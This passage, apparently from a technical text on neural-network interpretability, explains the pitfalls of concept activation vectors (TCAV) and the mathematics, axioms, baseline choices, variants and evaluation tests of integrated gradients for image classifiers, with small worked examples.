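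They also used this dependence to study a network trained on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They made separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. The left-hand CAV scored high for this class, while the right-hand one often scored no differently from random CAVs. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, as it should for a class defined partly by position.

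The same technique exposed a flaw in the melanoma network's CAV for "dark borders", the black areas at the edges of some skin photographs. The CAV was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the pictures made the CAVs for such non-medical features more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers. However, rulers in the photographs still appeared to count for malignancy at one layer and against it at another, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

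### Dependence on the probe set

A CAV can depend on the dataset used to learn it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They learned CAVs for 32 concepts from ADE20k, which has 19,733 labelled images, and again from Pascal, which has 10,103. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.1, close to what one would expect of unrelated directions. It should have been near 1 if a CAV depended only on the network and the concept. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling", 0.01 for "bag", and slightly negative for "rock".

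On average, a CAV ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about nine times out of ten, so poor classifiers don't explain this. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the difference between the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images. Part of the gap may also come from using linear classifiers, whose weights reflect unrelated variation in the activations. CAVs computed as differences of means might have been more alike. The comparison was between vectors, so we don't know how much the TCAV scores would have differed. Still, a vector that changes this much with the source of the pictures can hardly be the single direction that represents "rock" in that network.

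Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing probe pictures that resemble the network's training data. For the pedestrian detector, that means using crosswalk photos from the car's own camera instead of a search engine. The contrast pictures need the same care, as the melanoma example showed. Anyone who supplies the probe set can also manipulate the score through their choice of pictures.

### Correlation mistaken for cause

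A concept can score high even if the network ignores it, if it often appears with something the network uses. In the earlier toy network, the pedestrian logit was 3a₁ − a₂, and a₃ was 1 for pictures with a crosswalk and 0 for all others. Suppose a₁ is 1 for pictures with a person and 0 for all others, and people appear in half of the crosswalk pictures but a tenth of the random ones, which contain no crosswalks. If a₂ has the same average in both sets, the difference of means is (0.4, 0, 1). For every picture, the logit rises at a rate of about 1.1 along this direction, scaled to length 1, so "crosswalk" gets a TCAV score of 1.

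This score would pass every test described so far. The CAV separates the two sets of pictures perfectly, new random sets barely change it, and the t-test finds a consistent effect. Collecting more pictures from the same sources wouldn't help.

The more direct test mentioned earlier, editing the pictures themselves, measures the causal effect of the concept instead. It compares each pedestrian picture with a crosswalk to the same picture without one:

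causal effect = average of (logit with crosswalk − logit without crosswalk)

In the toy network, this edit changes only a₃, which doesn't enter the logit, so the effect is zero. TCAV gives a different result because people are one of the differences between the crosswalk pictures and the random ones.

The engineer could fix this problem by collecting crosswalk pictures with as few people as the random ones. The difference of means would become (0, 0, 1), and the score would drop to 0. But this only works for differences someone has thought of. It also fails if the network has merged two concepts, as with "red" and "triangle" in the third version of Elements. Only an edited image, such as a red square, could separate the two concepts, and the network's response to such an unfamiliar image might not be typical.

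Real experiments have similar problems. Aslam and colleagues trained three networks to tell blond from non-blond people in photographs of celebrities. In this dataset, 99.35 per cent of blond people wear no necktie, so a network might learn to treat a necktie as a sign of other hair colours. The concept "necktie" scored close to 1 for the non-blond class in most tests, which Aslam and colleagues take as evidence that their CAVs point in the right direction. But the CAVs came from photographs with and without neckties, and most people who wear neckties are men. The CAVs therefore probably point towards male faces and short hair as well, and a network that ignored neckties could have produced the same scores.

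In bird photographs, an attribute may be common in one species and rare in another, so its CAV can partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues tried to remove this influence by building a second direction, for which they compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaged the results. The share of pictures with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two directions. They point out that a smoother score can't correct this, because it deals only with noise in the CAV and not with what the CAV represents.

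### Checks before relying on a score

The engineer should test a CAV's accuracy on equal numbers of held-back concept and random pictures, since otherwise a classifier that labels every picture "random" can appear accurate. There is no agreed minimum accuracy, but Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest comparing the concept with the class it is supposed to explain. If the concept is harder to detect, the network is unlikely to use it to recognise the class. In one of their experiments, an explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

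Random controls show what a meaningless concept would score. Nicolson and colleagues train CAVs on random pictures alone and use their average score at the same layer as the neutral point, rather than assuming 0.5. They also compare the CAVs of related concepts. If the CAVs for the "regular" and "irregular" versions of a feature are unusually similar, the labels are probably wrong, even if the scores look good.

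The engineer should also compute the score at several layers and report every result, because someone who picks a layer after seeing the scores can often find one that supports the expected answer. If the scores from different layers conflict, the engineer shouldn't draw a general conclusion about the concept.

Only an intervention on the input tests for a causal effect. An engineer who paints out the crosswalks should also paint out a similar area of plain road in the same pictures as a control, since any retouching may leave traces that affect the logit. If removing crosswalks lowers the logit clearly more than the control does, the network relies on them. Such edits take time and are difficult for concepts like "rainy" that affect the whole picture. Running TCAV on dozens of concepts takes much less work, so it makes sense to use it to decide which ones to edit.

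## How do integrated gradients divide a prediction among its inputs?

Integrated gradients (IG) give each input feature a share of a single output. The obvious candidate for that share is the feature's entry in the gradient, but Sundararajan and colleagues start from a small function for which this fails:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the input is 2, and 0 stands for missing information, then x has raised the output from 0 to 1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero and x gets no credit.

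Confident classifiers have the same problem. A probability close to 1 hardly rises with the logit, so even the pixels that show the pedestrian may have tiny gradients. TCAV avoids this case by using the logit, but its sensitivities are also derivatives at a single point, so they are tiny if the logit is flat there.

### Adding up gradients along a line

IG uses the gradients at many points between the baseline and the input. With a black image as the baseline, this amounts to fading the frame in from black and recording the gradient at every stage. The attribution of feature *i* is

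IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the function that turns an input into the output under study, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The number α marks a position on the straight line between them, with the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. The integral averages the gradient's entry for feature *i* along that line. IG multiplies this average by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value, so a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero.

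For the function f, the point at position α on the path from the baseline 0 to the input 2 is 2α. The gradient is 1 up to α = ½ and 0 after that, so its average along the path is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance from the baseline to the input gives an attribution of 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

### Why the attributions add up

The attributions always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness. To see why, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term for each feature:

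g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

Integrating the right-hand side term by term from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), so the attributions sum to this difference.

If the frame scores 0.88 and a black image scores 0.02, the attributions of all the pixels add up to 0.86. An engineer can add them up by region and might find 0.5 on the pedestrian, 0.3 on the crosswalk and 0.06 elsewhere. If the engineer attributed the logit instead of the probability, the total would be different and the proportions might be too.

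The proof has to allow for kinks in ReLU networks, where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas repaired the proof for functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which covers common networks.

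Their proof also requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. For max(x₁, x₂), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the line because the two features are tied at every point, so IG is undefined. A patch of evenly white sky could cause such ties in a network that takes the maximum of neighbouring filter responses. The software would still return numbers, but they would depend on how it breaks ties.

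### How many steps?

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over *m* equally spaced points:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x′_i) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m

With 20 steps, the points for the function f are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at the nine points below 1 and 0 at the points above it. At 1 itself, where f has a kink, most software sets the gradient to 0. The sum is then 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. With 200 steps, 99 points lie below 1 and the sum is 0.99, closer to the true value of 1.

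The true attributions of a large network aren't known in advance, but completeness gives their total, which takes only two runs of the network to compute. In this example, the total is f(2) − f(0) = 1, so a result of 0.9 is too low by 0.1 and more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of the total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The error also depends on where the gradients are sampled. Using the midpoints of the 20 intervals instead of their right-hand ends makes the sum for f exactly 1.

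The check can miss errors that cancel out. For example, when both inputs to f(x₁) − f(x₂) are 2, the true attributions are 1 and −1. Calculating them with 20 steps gives 0.9 and −0.9, which add up to the correct total of 0 although both are wrong. Repeating the calculation with 200 steps would reveal the error.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to judge attribution methods by experiment. For example, if deleting the highest-ranked pixels lowers the score, the reason may be that the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. They instead listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have, and looked for a method that has them all.

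| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero. |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that produce the same output for every input get the same attributions. |
| Linearity | If a function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. |
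| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline, they get equal attributions. |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). |

IG satisfies all six properties wherever it is defined. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, and the function f is a counterexample. Because of linearity, an engineer can find out why "pedestrian" scored higher than "cyclist" by subtracting the attributions for the cyclist logit from those for the pedestrian logit.

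Two older methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate implementation invariance. They replace gradients with differences over large steps, for which the chain rule doesn't hold in general. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote one function as two different networks, and each method gave the two networks different attributions. They consider this a defect because training can arrive at different weights for the same function by accident. But because IG satisfies the axiom, it gives the same pixel attributions to two networks that compute the same function by different internal steps, so it can't show how a network reached its output.

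### Two answers for one function

The axioms in the table still allow different attributions for the same prediction. One example is a model that outputs min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so the gradient is (1, 0). IG therefore attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

The Shapley-Shubik method switches the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. If x₁ is switched first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ is switched, so x₂ gets the full credit of 1. In the opposite order, x₁ gets the full credit. The method averages each feature's credit over all orders, which gives each feature ½.

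Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and the function itself doesn't determine which is better. Lowering x₂ from 3 to 2 would change nothing, because x₁ limits the output. But setting x₂ to 0 would bring the output to 0, so x₂ was necessary, and an engineer would be wrong to read the IG result as "x₂ didn't matter". Similarly, if a detector's score equals the weaker of two cues, such as a head and a pair of legs, IG may credit only the weaker cue, even though covering the other would also bring the score to zero.

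IG can look more reasonable on other functions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂ with a baseline of zero and both inputs at 2. Shapley-Shubik again gives each feature half of the output. IG divides it in proportion to the number of times each feature enters the product, so x₁ gets 100/101. They find IG's division more equitable. But setting either feature to zero would make the product zero, so one could also argue for equal shares.

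IG attributions can also change abruptly when two inputs are nearly equal. For min(x₁, x₂), IG gives all the credit to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and all of it to x₂ at (1.01, 1). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) use the function |x₁ − x₂| in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* to show that an arbitrarily small change in the input can move an attribution from −1 to 1. They also prove that a small change in the input can change the attributions only a little if the gradient itself changes gradually. The abrupt changes can occur in networks that use ReLU or maximum functions.

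The practical argument for IG is stronger. Shapley-Shubik averages over all n! orders in which *n* features can be switched from baseline to input, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sampling a few orders doesn't help much, because each one takes 10,000 runs of the network. Many of the images in those runs also mix pixels from the input and the baseline, and may look like nothing in the training data.

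### From cost sharing to a claim of uniqueness

IG and Shapley-Shubik both follow paths from the baseline to the input. IG takes the straight line, while each order in Shapley-Shubik is a path that changes one feature at a time. Any path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, defines a method of its own:

A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i × γ_i′(t) dt

These are called path methods. They all satisfy completeness, by the same proof as before, but they divide the total differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). With x₁ on the horizontal axis, each path crosses a square of area 1. The area under the path is the attribution of x₁, and the area above it is the attribution of x₂. The straight line gives each feature ½. A path that runs along the bottom of the square and then up its right side gives the whole total to x₂.

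The mathematics comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, a function gives a project's cost for any combination of the participants' demands, and the problem is to decide how much each participant should pay. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the solution that corresponds to IG. In 2004 Eric Friedman proved that path methods, and averages of them, are the only solutions that satisfy dummy, linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues applied his theorem to networks and argued that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry, which would make IG the unique choice.

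Later work found mistakes in both steps. Friedman assumed that costs never fall when demands grow, and that nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for a network, where a feature can lower the output. Lundstrom and colleagues give a counterexample with the product x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Their path goes from the baseline to the input through (0, 1) and (1, 1). The product stays at 0 on the first segment, x₁ raises it to 1 on the second, and x₂ lowers it back to 0 on the third, so the attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This method satisfies dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance, yet it gives x₂ a negative attribution even though x₂ has the same value in the input as in the baseline. No average of Friedman's paths could produce that result, because no feature reverses direction along his paths.

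To rule out such detours, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls as the features move from the baseline towards the input. The theorem then holds for a broad class of networks. But the axioms still allow every method that averages attributions over paths without detours, including Shapley-Shubik, so the theorem doesn't single out IG.

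The symmetry step fails because the axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others, and it preserves symmetry for every function. They call it artificial and see no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a more practical method with curved paths and includes a proof that it satisfies symmetry. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry for every function, although the path Lerma and Lucas constructed is a counterexample.

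### Which axioms do single out IG?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found several sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. One set repairs the symmetry argument for single paths without detours by adding affine scale invariance. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, apart from stretching and shifting. When the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, symmetry requires the features to stay equal along the path, so the path is the diagonal. Stretching and shifting this diagonal gives a straight line from any other baseline to its input, which is the path IG uses.

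Another set of axioms includes proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features, and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (1, 3), the output is 64. IG divides it into 16 and 48, the same 1 to 3 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley-Shubik gives 19 and 45. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a network.

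Another set of conditions relies on symmetric monotonicity, which requires, among other things, that if the output responds at least as strongly to one feature as to another everywhere between the baseline and the input, the first gets at least as much credit per unit of change. Finally, one can require that credit for a product of powers, such as x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, be divided in proportion to the exponents, and extend this rule to other functions by approximating them with sums of such products.

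*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that every characterisation of IG fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This is overstated for the path, since proportionality and symmetric monotonicity single out IG among all methods that use a baseline. But each set of axioms includes at least one that a reasonable person could reject, and none determines the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

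Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of a path from the division of credit along it. They prove that once the path is fixed, the path-method formula is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. An engineer who accepts the axioms has no reason to adjust the formula, but still has to justify the baseline and the path.

### Crediting internal units instead of pixels

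IG can also divide an output among the units of a hidden layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to split each pixel's attribution into the parts that flow through each unit. A unit's conductance is the total that flows through it:

conductance of y = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i dα

As a small example, take two pixels with the value 1 and a baseline of 0. Let the hidden units be a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁, and let the logit be a₁ × a₂, which is 2 for this input. The attributions flow as follows:

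| | Through a₁ | Through a₂ | Total for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total for the unit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right-hand column contains the ordinary IG attributions, and the bottom row contains the conductances. Each set adds up to 2, so completeness holds for the layer as well as for the pixels. Unlike the pixel attributions, conductance depends on the network's internal steps.

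One could instead treat the layer as the input and draw a straight line between its activations at the baseline and at the actual input, but the result may differ. Suppose a single pixel rises from 0 to 1, the units are a₁ = x and a₂ = x², and the output is again a₁ × a₂. A straight line in activation space gives each unit ½. Conductance gives ⅓ and ⅔, because it follows the curve that the activations trace as the pixel brightens. "IG at a hidden layer" can mean either method, so anyone reporting it should state which one they used.

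Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, recognised that conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. It therefore takes less computation, since one can multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the unit's activation. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find important units in a language model that ranks documents for a search query. The path may reverse direction, since a unit's activation can rise and then fall as the picture fades in. Lundstrom and colleagues see this as a use for such paths, which their extra axiom excludes. Dhamdhere and colleagues don't claim that conductance is the only sound definition.

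"How Important Is a Neuron?" tested conductance on 100 photographs with Inception, an image classifier of the 2010s. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the prediction after an average of 3.7 filters, out of 5,484. When filters were removed one at a time, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the logit. A simpler measure, the product of gradient and activation, had a correlation of 0.92, but the paper argues that the test favours this measure because removing a single filter closely resembles taking a gradient.

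Unlike a concept in TCAV, a unit with high conductance has no name, so a person has to work out what it responds to. Restricting the sum over pixels to one region of the picture helps, because it shows which units that region's credit flows through. Lundstrom and colleagues tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights, in which the right-hand light received most of the credit. They switched off the 1 per cent of units in one layer that contributed most to the attributions around that light. The attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, so the network could recognise a traffic light in this picture without those units.

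## When can integrated gradients be trusted?

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but not the attribution of each pixel. Those also depend on the baseline the engineer picks and on the network's gradients at blends of the baseline and the frame, which no camera would record. Two attribution maps of the same frame can therefore disagree even though both satisfy completeness.

### A black baseline cannot credit black pixels

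A pixel that equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, however much the network relies on it. With a black baseline, this happens to every black pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this is a problem if the network has to recognise a blackbird, and the same applies to a pedestrian in a black coat.

Suppose a toy detector looks at one pixel of the road, x₁, and one pixel of the coat, x₂, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its score is x₁(1 − x₂), which is high if the road is bright and the coat is dark. A frame with a white road and a black coat scores 1. IG then gives these attributions:

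| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Road pixel | Coat pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the black and white results | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blurred frame (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Average over many random frames | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Every row satisfies completeness, yet switching from a black to a white baseline reverses which pixel appears to matter. Sundararajan and colleagues call the black image the natural baseline for object recognition because its prediction is neutral. In this example, the white image's prediction is just as neutral, so neutrality can't determine which baseline to use.

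Zero can also be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, integrated gradients gives blood sugar no credit for the high predicted risk, even though that level would be fatal.

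### Blurred, noisy and averaged baselines

Like a black baseline, a baseline of any other single colour gives no credit to pixels of that colour. An alternative is to give each pixel the value farthest from its own, but Sturmfels and colleagues object that the resulting image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it hardly represents missing information. A blurred copy of the frame represents it better, but blurring barely changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so this baseline favours edges and fine texture over smooth surfaces. A random noise baseline has no such preference, but some pixels in the frame will match it by chance and get almost no credit. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes most of these gaps.

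Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses the same averaging with real pictures. It draws baselines from the training data:

EG_i(x) = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i

The average runs over random training pictures x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1. The attributions now add up to the frame's score minus the average score of the training pictures. If the training pictures score 0.2 on average, the attributions for the frame that scored 0.88 total 0.68, and they explain why it scored higher than usual. The estimate needs more samples than ordinary IG to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also criticises the method for often overrating irrelevant background.

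The best baseline seems to vary with the task. *Guided Integrated Gradients* measured how well IG's attributions separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an Inception network on ordinary photographs, IG scored 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white averaged, and 0.689 with two random images averaged. For a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, the same baselines scored 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791, which reverses the order. An engineer should therefore report the baseline with every map and check whether the conclusion holds with a different one.

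### Noise along the straight path

Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of an Inception network as a picture faded in from black. The output rose early and then flattened, so most of the credit comes from very dark versions of the picture. *Guided Integrated Gradients* shows an example in which the output hardly changes over the last 70 per cent of the path, although the gradients of individual pixels stay large there. The contributions of different pixels cancel when added together, but a single pixel's contributions need not cancel along the path, because its gradients at different points tend to be correlated. Pixels unrelated to the class can therefore build up attributions that the completeness check won't detect.

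*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) replaces the fading with blurring. Its method, Blur IG, starts from a picture so blurred that it contains no information and sharpens it step by step until it matches the input. A black coat turns grey when blurred, so its pixels change along the path and can get credit. The most blurred picture still serves as a baseline, although Xu et al. say the method removes the need for one, and the engineer has to choose how strongly to blur it.

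The argument for blurring is that a path should only remove features, never create them. As a Gaussian blur increases, no bright or dark spot becomes more pronounced. A path from a noise image introduces spots that aren't in the input, and the network may respond to them. In one example from the Blur IG paper, a network correctly labelled a container "eggnog". IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container, while Blur IG highlighted the packaging label. The network classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map.

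Guided IG uses the network's gradients to choose its path. At each step, it considers the pixels that have not reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients. This avoids changing pixels where the network is most sensitive, but it can take credit away from features that matter. For the function x₁ + x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), IG gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. Guided IG moves x₂ all the way to 1 first, because its gradient at the baseline is zero, and the output stays at 0. It then moves x₁ and gives it the whole 2, leaving x₂ with nothing, even though setting x₂ back to 0 would halve the output.

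The same function shows that Guided IG isn't linear. Applied separately to x₁ and to x₁x₂, it gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which add up to (1.5, 0.5) instead of the (2, 0) it gives for the whole function. So an engineer using Guided IG can no longer compare two classes by subtracting their attributions.

Other methods keep the path close to realistic pictures (the data manifold). They move through the internal space of a generative model, a network trained to produce images, and turn each point into a picture. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no second network. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between input and baseline into simple patterns. The path brings in the strongest patterns first, which usually hold the large shapes, and the fine detail last.

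The Spectral IG paper says that the method preserves all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but it proves a narrower form of symmetry than the original axiom. It shows that if rotating or mirroring the image never changes the output, the attributions rotate or mirror with the image. The original axiom covers any two interchangeable pixels. For example, a network might multiply the two upper pixels of a two-by-two image that is white except for a black pixel at the bottom right. The upper pixels have equal values and play the same role, but the strongest pattern brightens the left one more than the right one. With the paper's settings, Spectral IG gives the left pixel about 0.28 and the right pixel about 0.72, whereas IG gives each 0.5.

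### Changing the weights instead of the path

Some variants keep the straight path but divide the credit along it differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several methods as rules for dividing the change in output at each step among the inputs. IG divides it roughly in proportion to the gradients, and IDGI in proportion to their squares. Squaring suppresses small gradients, but for the sum 3x₁ + x₂, with both inputs rising from 0 to 1, IDGI gives 3.6 and 0.4, while IG gives the obvious answer of 3 and 1. *IDGI* (2023) acknowledges that the method does not satisfy linearity.

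*Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) instead multiplies the gradients by a weight that depends on the position along the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over baselines along the straight line, and proves that this is equivalent to using a weight that grows towards the input. Weighting the gradients this way breaks completeness. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, spreading the baselines evenly between 0 and the input 2 reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.25, because the function rises only in the first half of the path, where the weights are smaller.

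All the methods in the following table give zero to a feature that never affects the output, and none of them depends on how the network is built internally. They differ on three other axioms:

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes |
| Blur IG | yes, relative to the blurred picture | yes | no, since a pixel's path depends on its neighbours |
| Guided IG | yes | no | yes |
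| Manifold paths | only if the path ends exactly at the input | yes | not guaranteed |
| Spectral IG | yes | yes | only for rotations and reflections |
| IDGI on top of IG | yes | no | yes |
| Path-Sampled IG | no | yes | yes |

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) also changes the function. Its method, Reveal-IG, integrates the network's average output over a distribution of pictures that changes gradually along the path, rather than the output at one faded picture.

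### Deletion and insertion tests

Most claims that one attribution method beats another are based on tests that remove pixels. A deletion test removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the network's confidence in the class as it does so. If the attributions are good, confidence drops quickly, so a lower average confidence is better. An insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better.

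Kim, Lee and colleagues report both, and subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to cancel some of the effects of altering the pictures. For IG on ordinary photographs with the network ResNet18, the difference is 0.256 − 0.097 = 0.159. Their results for three image networks include two manifold methods, EIG and MIG:

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
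| EIG | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.191 |
| MIG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The manifold paths do no better than the straight line, which suggests that unrealistic images on the path aren't the main source of noise, or that these generative models don't avoid them well enough. The gains from Blur IG and Spectral IG are large, but they don't hold everywhere. Spectral IG had the best difference in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network, but for flower photographs with VGG16 it scored 0.322, against 0.318 for plain IG. It takes about 16 per cent longer to compute than IG, and in a pilot study on text it came close to IG only when its settings made the path nearly straight. The developers made these measurements themselves, on networks that are old by current standards.

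A larger problem is that confidence may drop only because the network was never trained on pictures with missing pixels. This problem led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms. Sturmfels and colleagues note that IG has a similar weakness, since the network was not trained on the faded pictures along IG's path either.

The value used to replace deleted pixels also matters. Painting a black pixel black removes nothing, and a pixel's neighbours often reveal what was there. When Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs, baselines made from training images or uniform noise did well in most deletion tests. The blurred baseline caught up when the test removed pixels by blurring them. A deletion test therefore favours methods that represent missing information the same way it does. When the researchers removed a box around the centre of the highlighted area instead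 of single pixels, all the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than random attributions.

Retraining the network on the altered pictures ensures that they resemble its training data. If accuracy remains low, the removed pixels held information that the rest of the picture doesn't. Kim, Lee and colleagues did this with small photographs in ten classes. After they removed the half of the pixels that Spectral IG ranked highest, accuracy fell to about 30 per cent, lower than for any other method they tried. But the retrained network may use different features from the original. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of two nearly identical features. An attribution method may correctly credit that feature alone. If that feature is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses the other one, so accuracy hardly falls and the correct attribution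 looks wrong.

Another check compares the map with the object's position in the picture. *Guided Integrated Gradients* included an edge detector in this comparison, which uses no information from the network. The edge detector scored 0.610 for the Inception network, not far below IG's 0.655, and beat IG by 0.606 to 0.557 on a second collection of photographs. Guided IG scored higher than both, at 0.712 and 0.630. On the retinal photographs, however, Guided IG scored 0.619, well below IG. Forcing its path to return to the straight line at regular points raised the score to 0.863. Even a perfect score would show only that the map marks the object, which may not be what the network used.

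Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate this with handwritten digits whose top left corner encodes the correct answer as a shade of grey. An edge detector produces a convincing map of the digit. Expected gradients highlight the corner, and removing the corner from the test pictures confirms that the network relies heavily on it. Planting a clue like this lets researchers check a map against a known answer, at least for that clue.

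### Does the map depend on the trained weights?

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed comparing the attributions for a trained network with those for the same network with random weights. This test doesn't require removing pixels or knowing the right answer in advance. If the two maps look alike, the method may be showing the picture rather than what the network has learned. According to *GANMEX*, the maps of existing attribution methods changed rather little in that study, even after complete randomisation.

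IG's formula makes such a result likely. With a black baseline, each attribution is the pixel's brightness times an average gradient. Suppose the pedestrian's white coat has a brightness of 0.9 and the road has a brightness of 0.1. In a random network, the gradients of coat and road pixels are about equally large, with random signs. The attributions on the coat will then be about nine times as large as those on the road, and a map that shows only their size will trace the coat's outline. Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, as is common. If the map also showed signs, the coat would be a random mixture of positive and negative pixels, unlike a map in which most of the coat counts in favour of "pedestrian".

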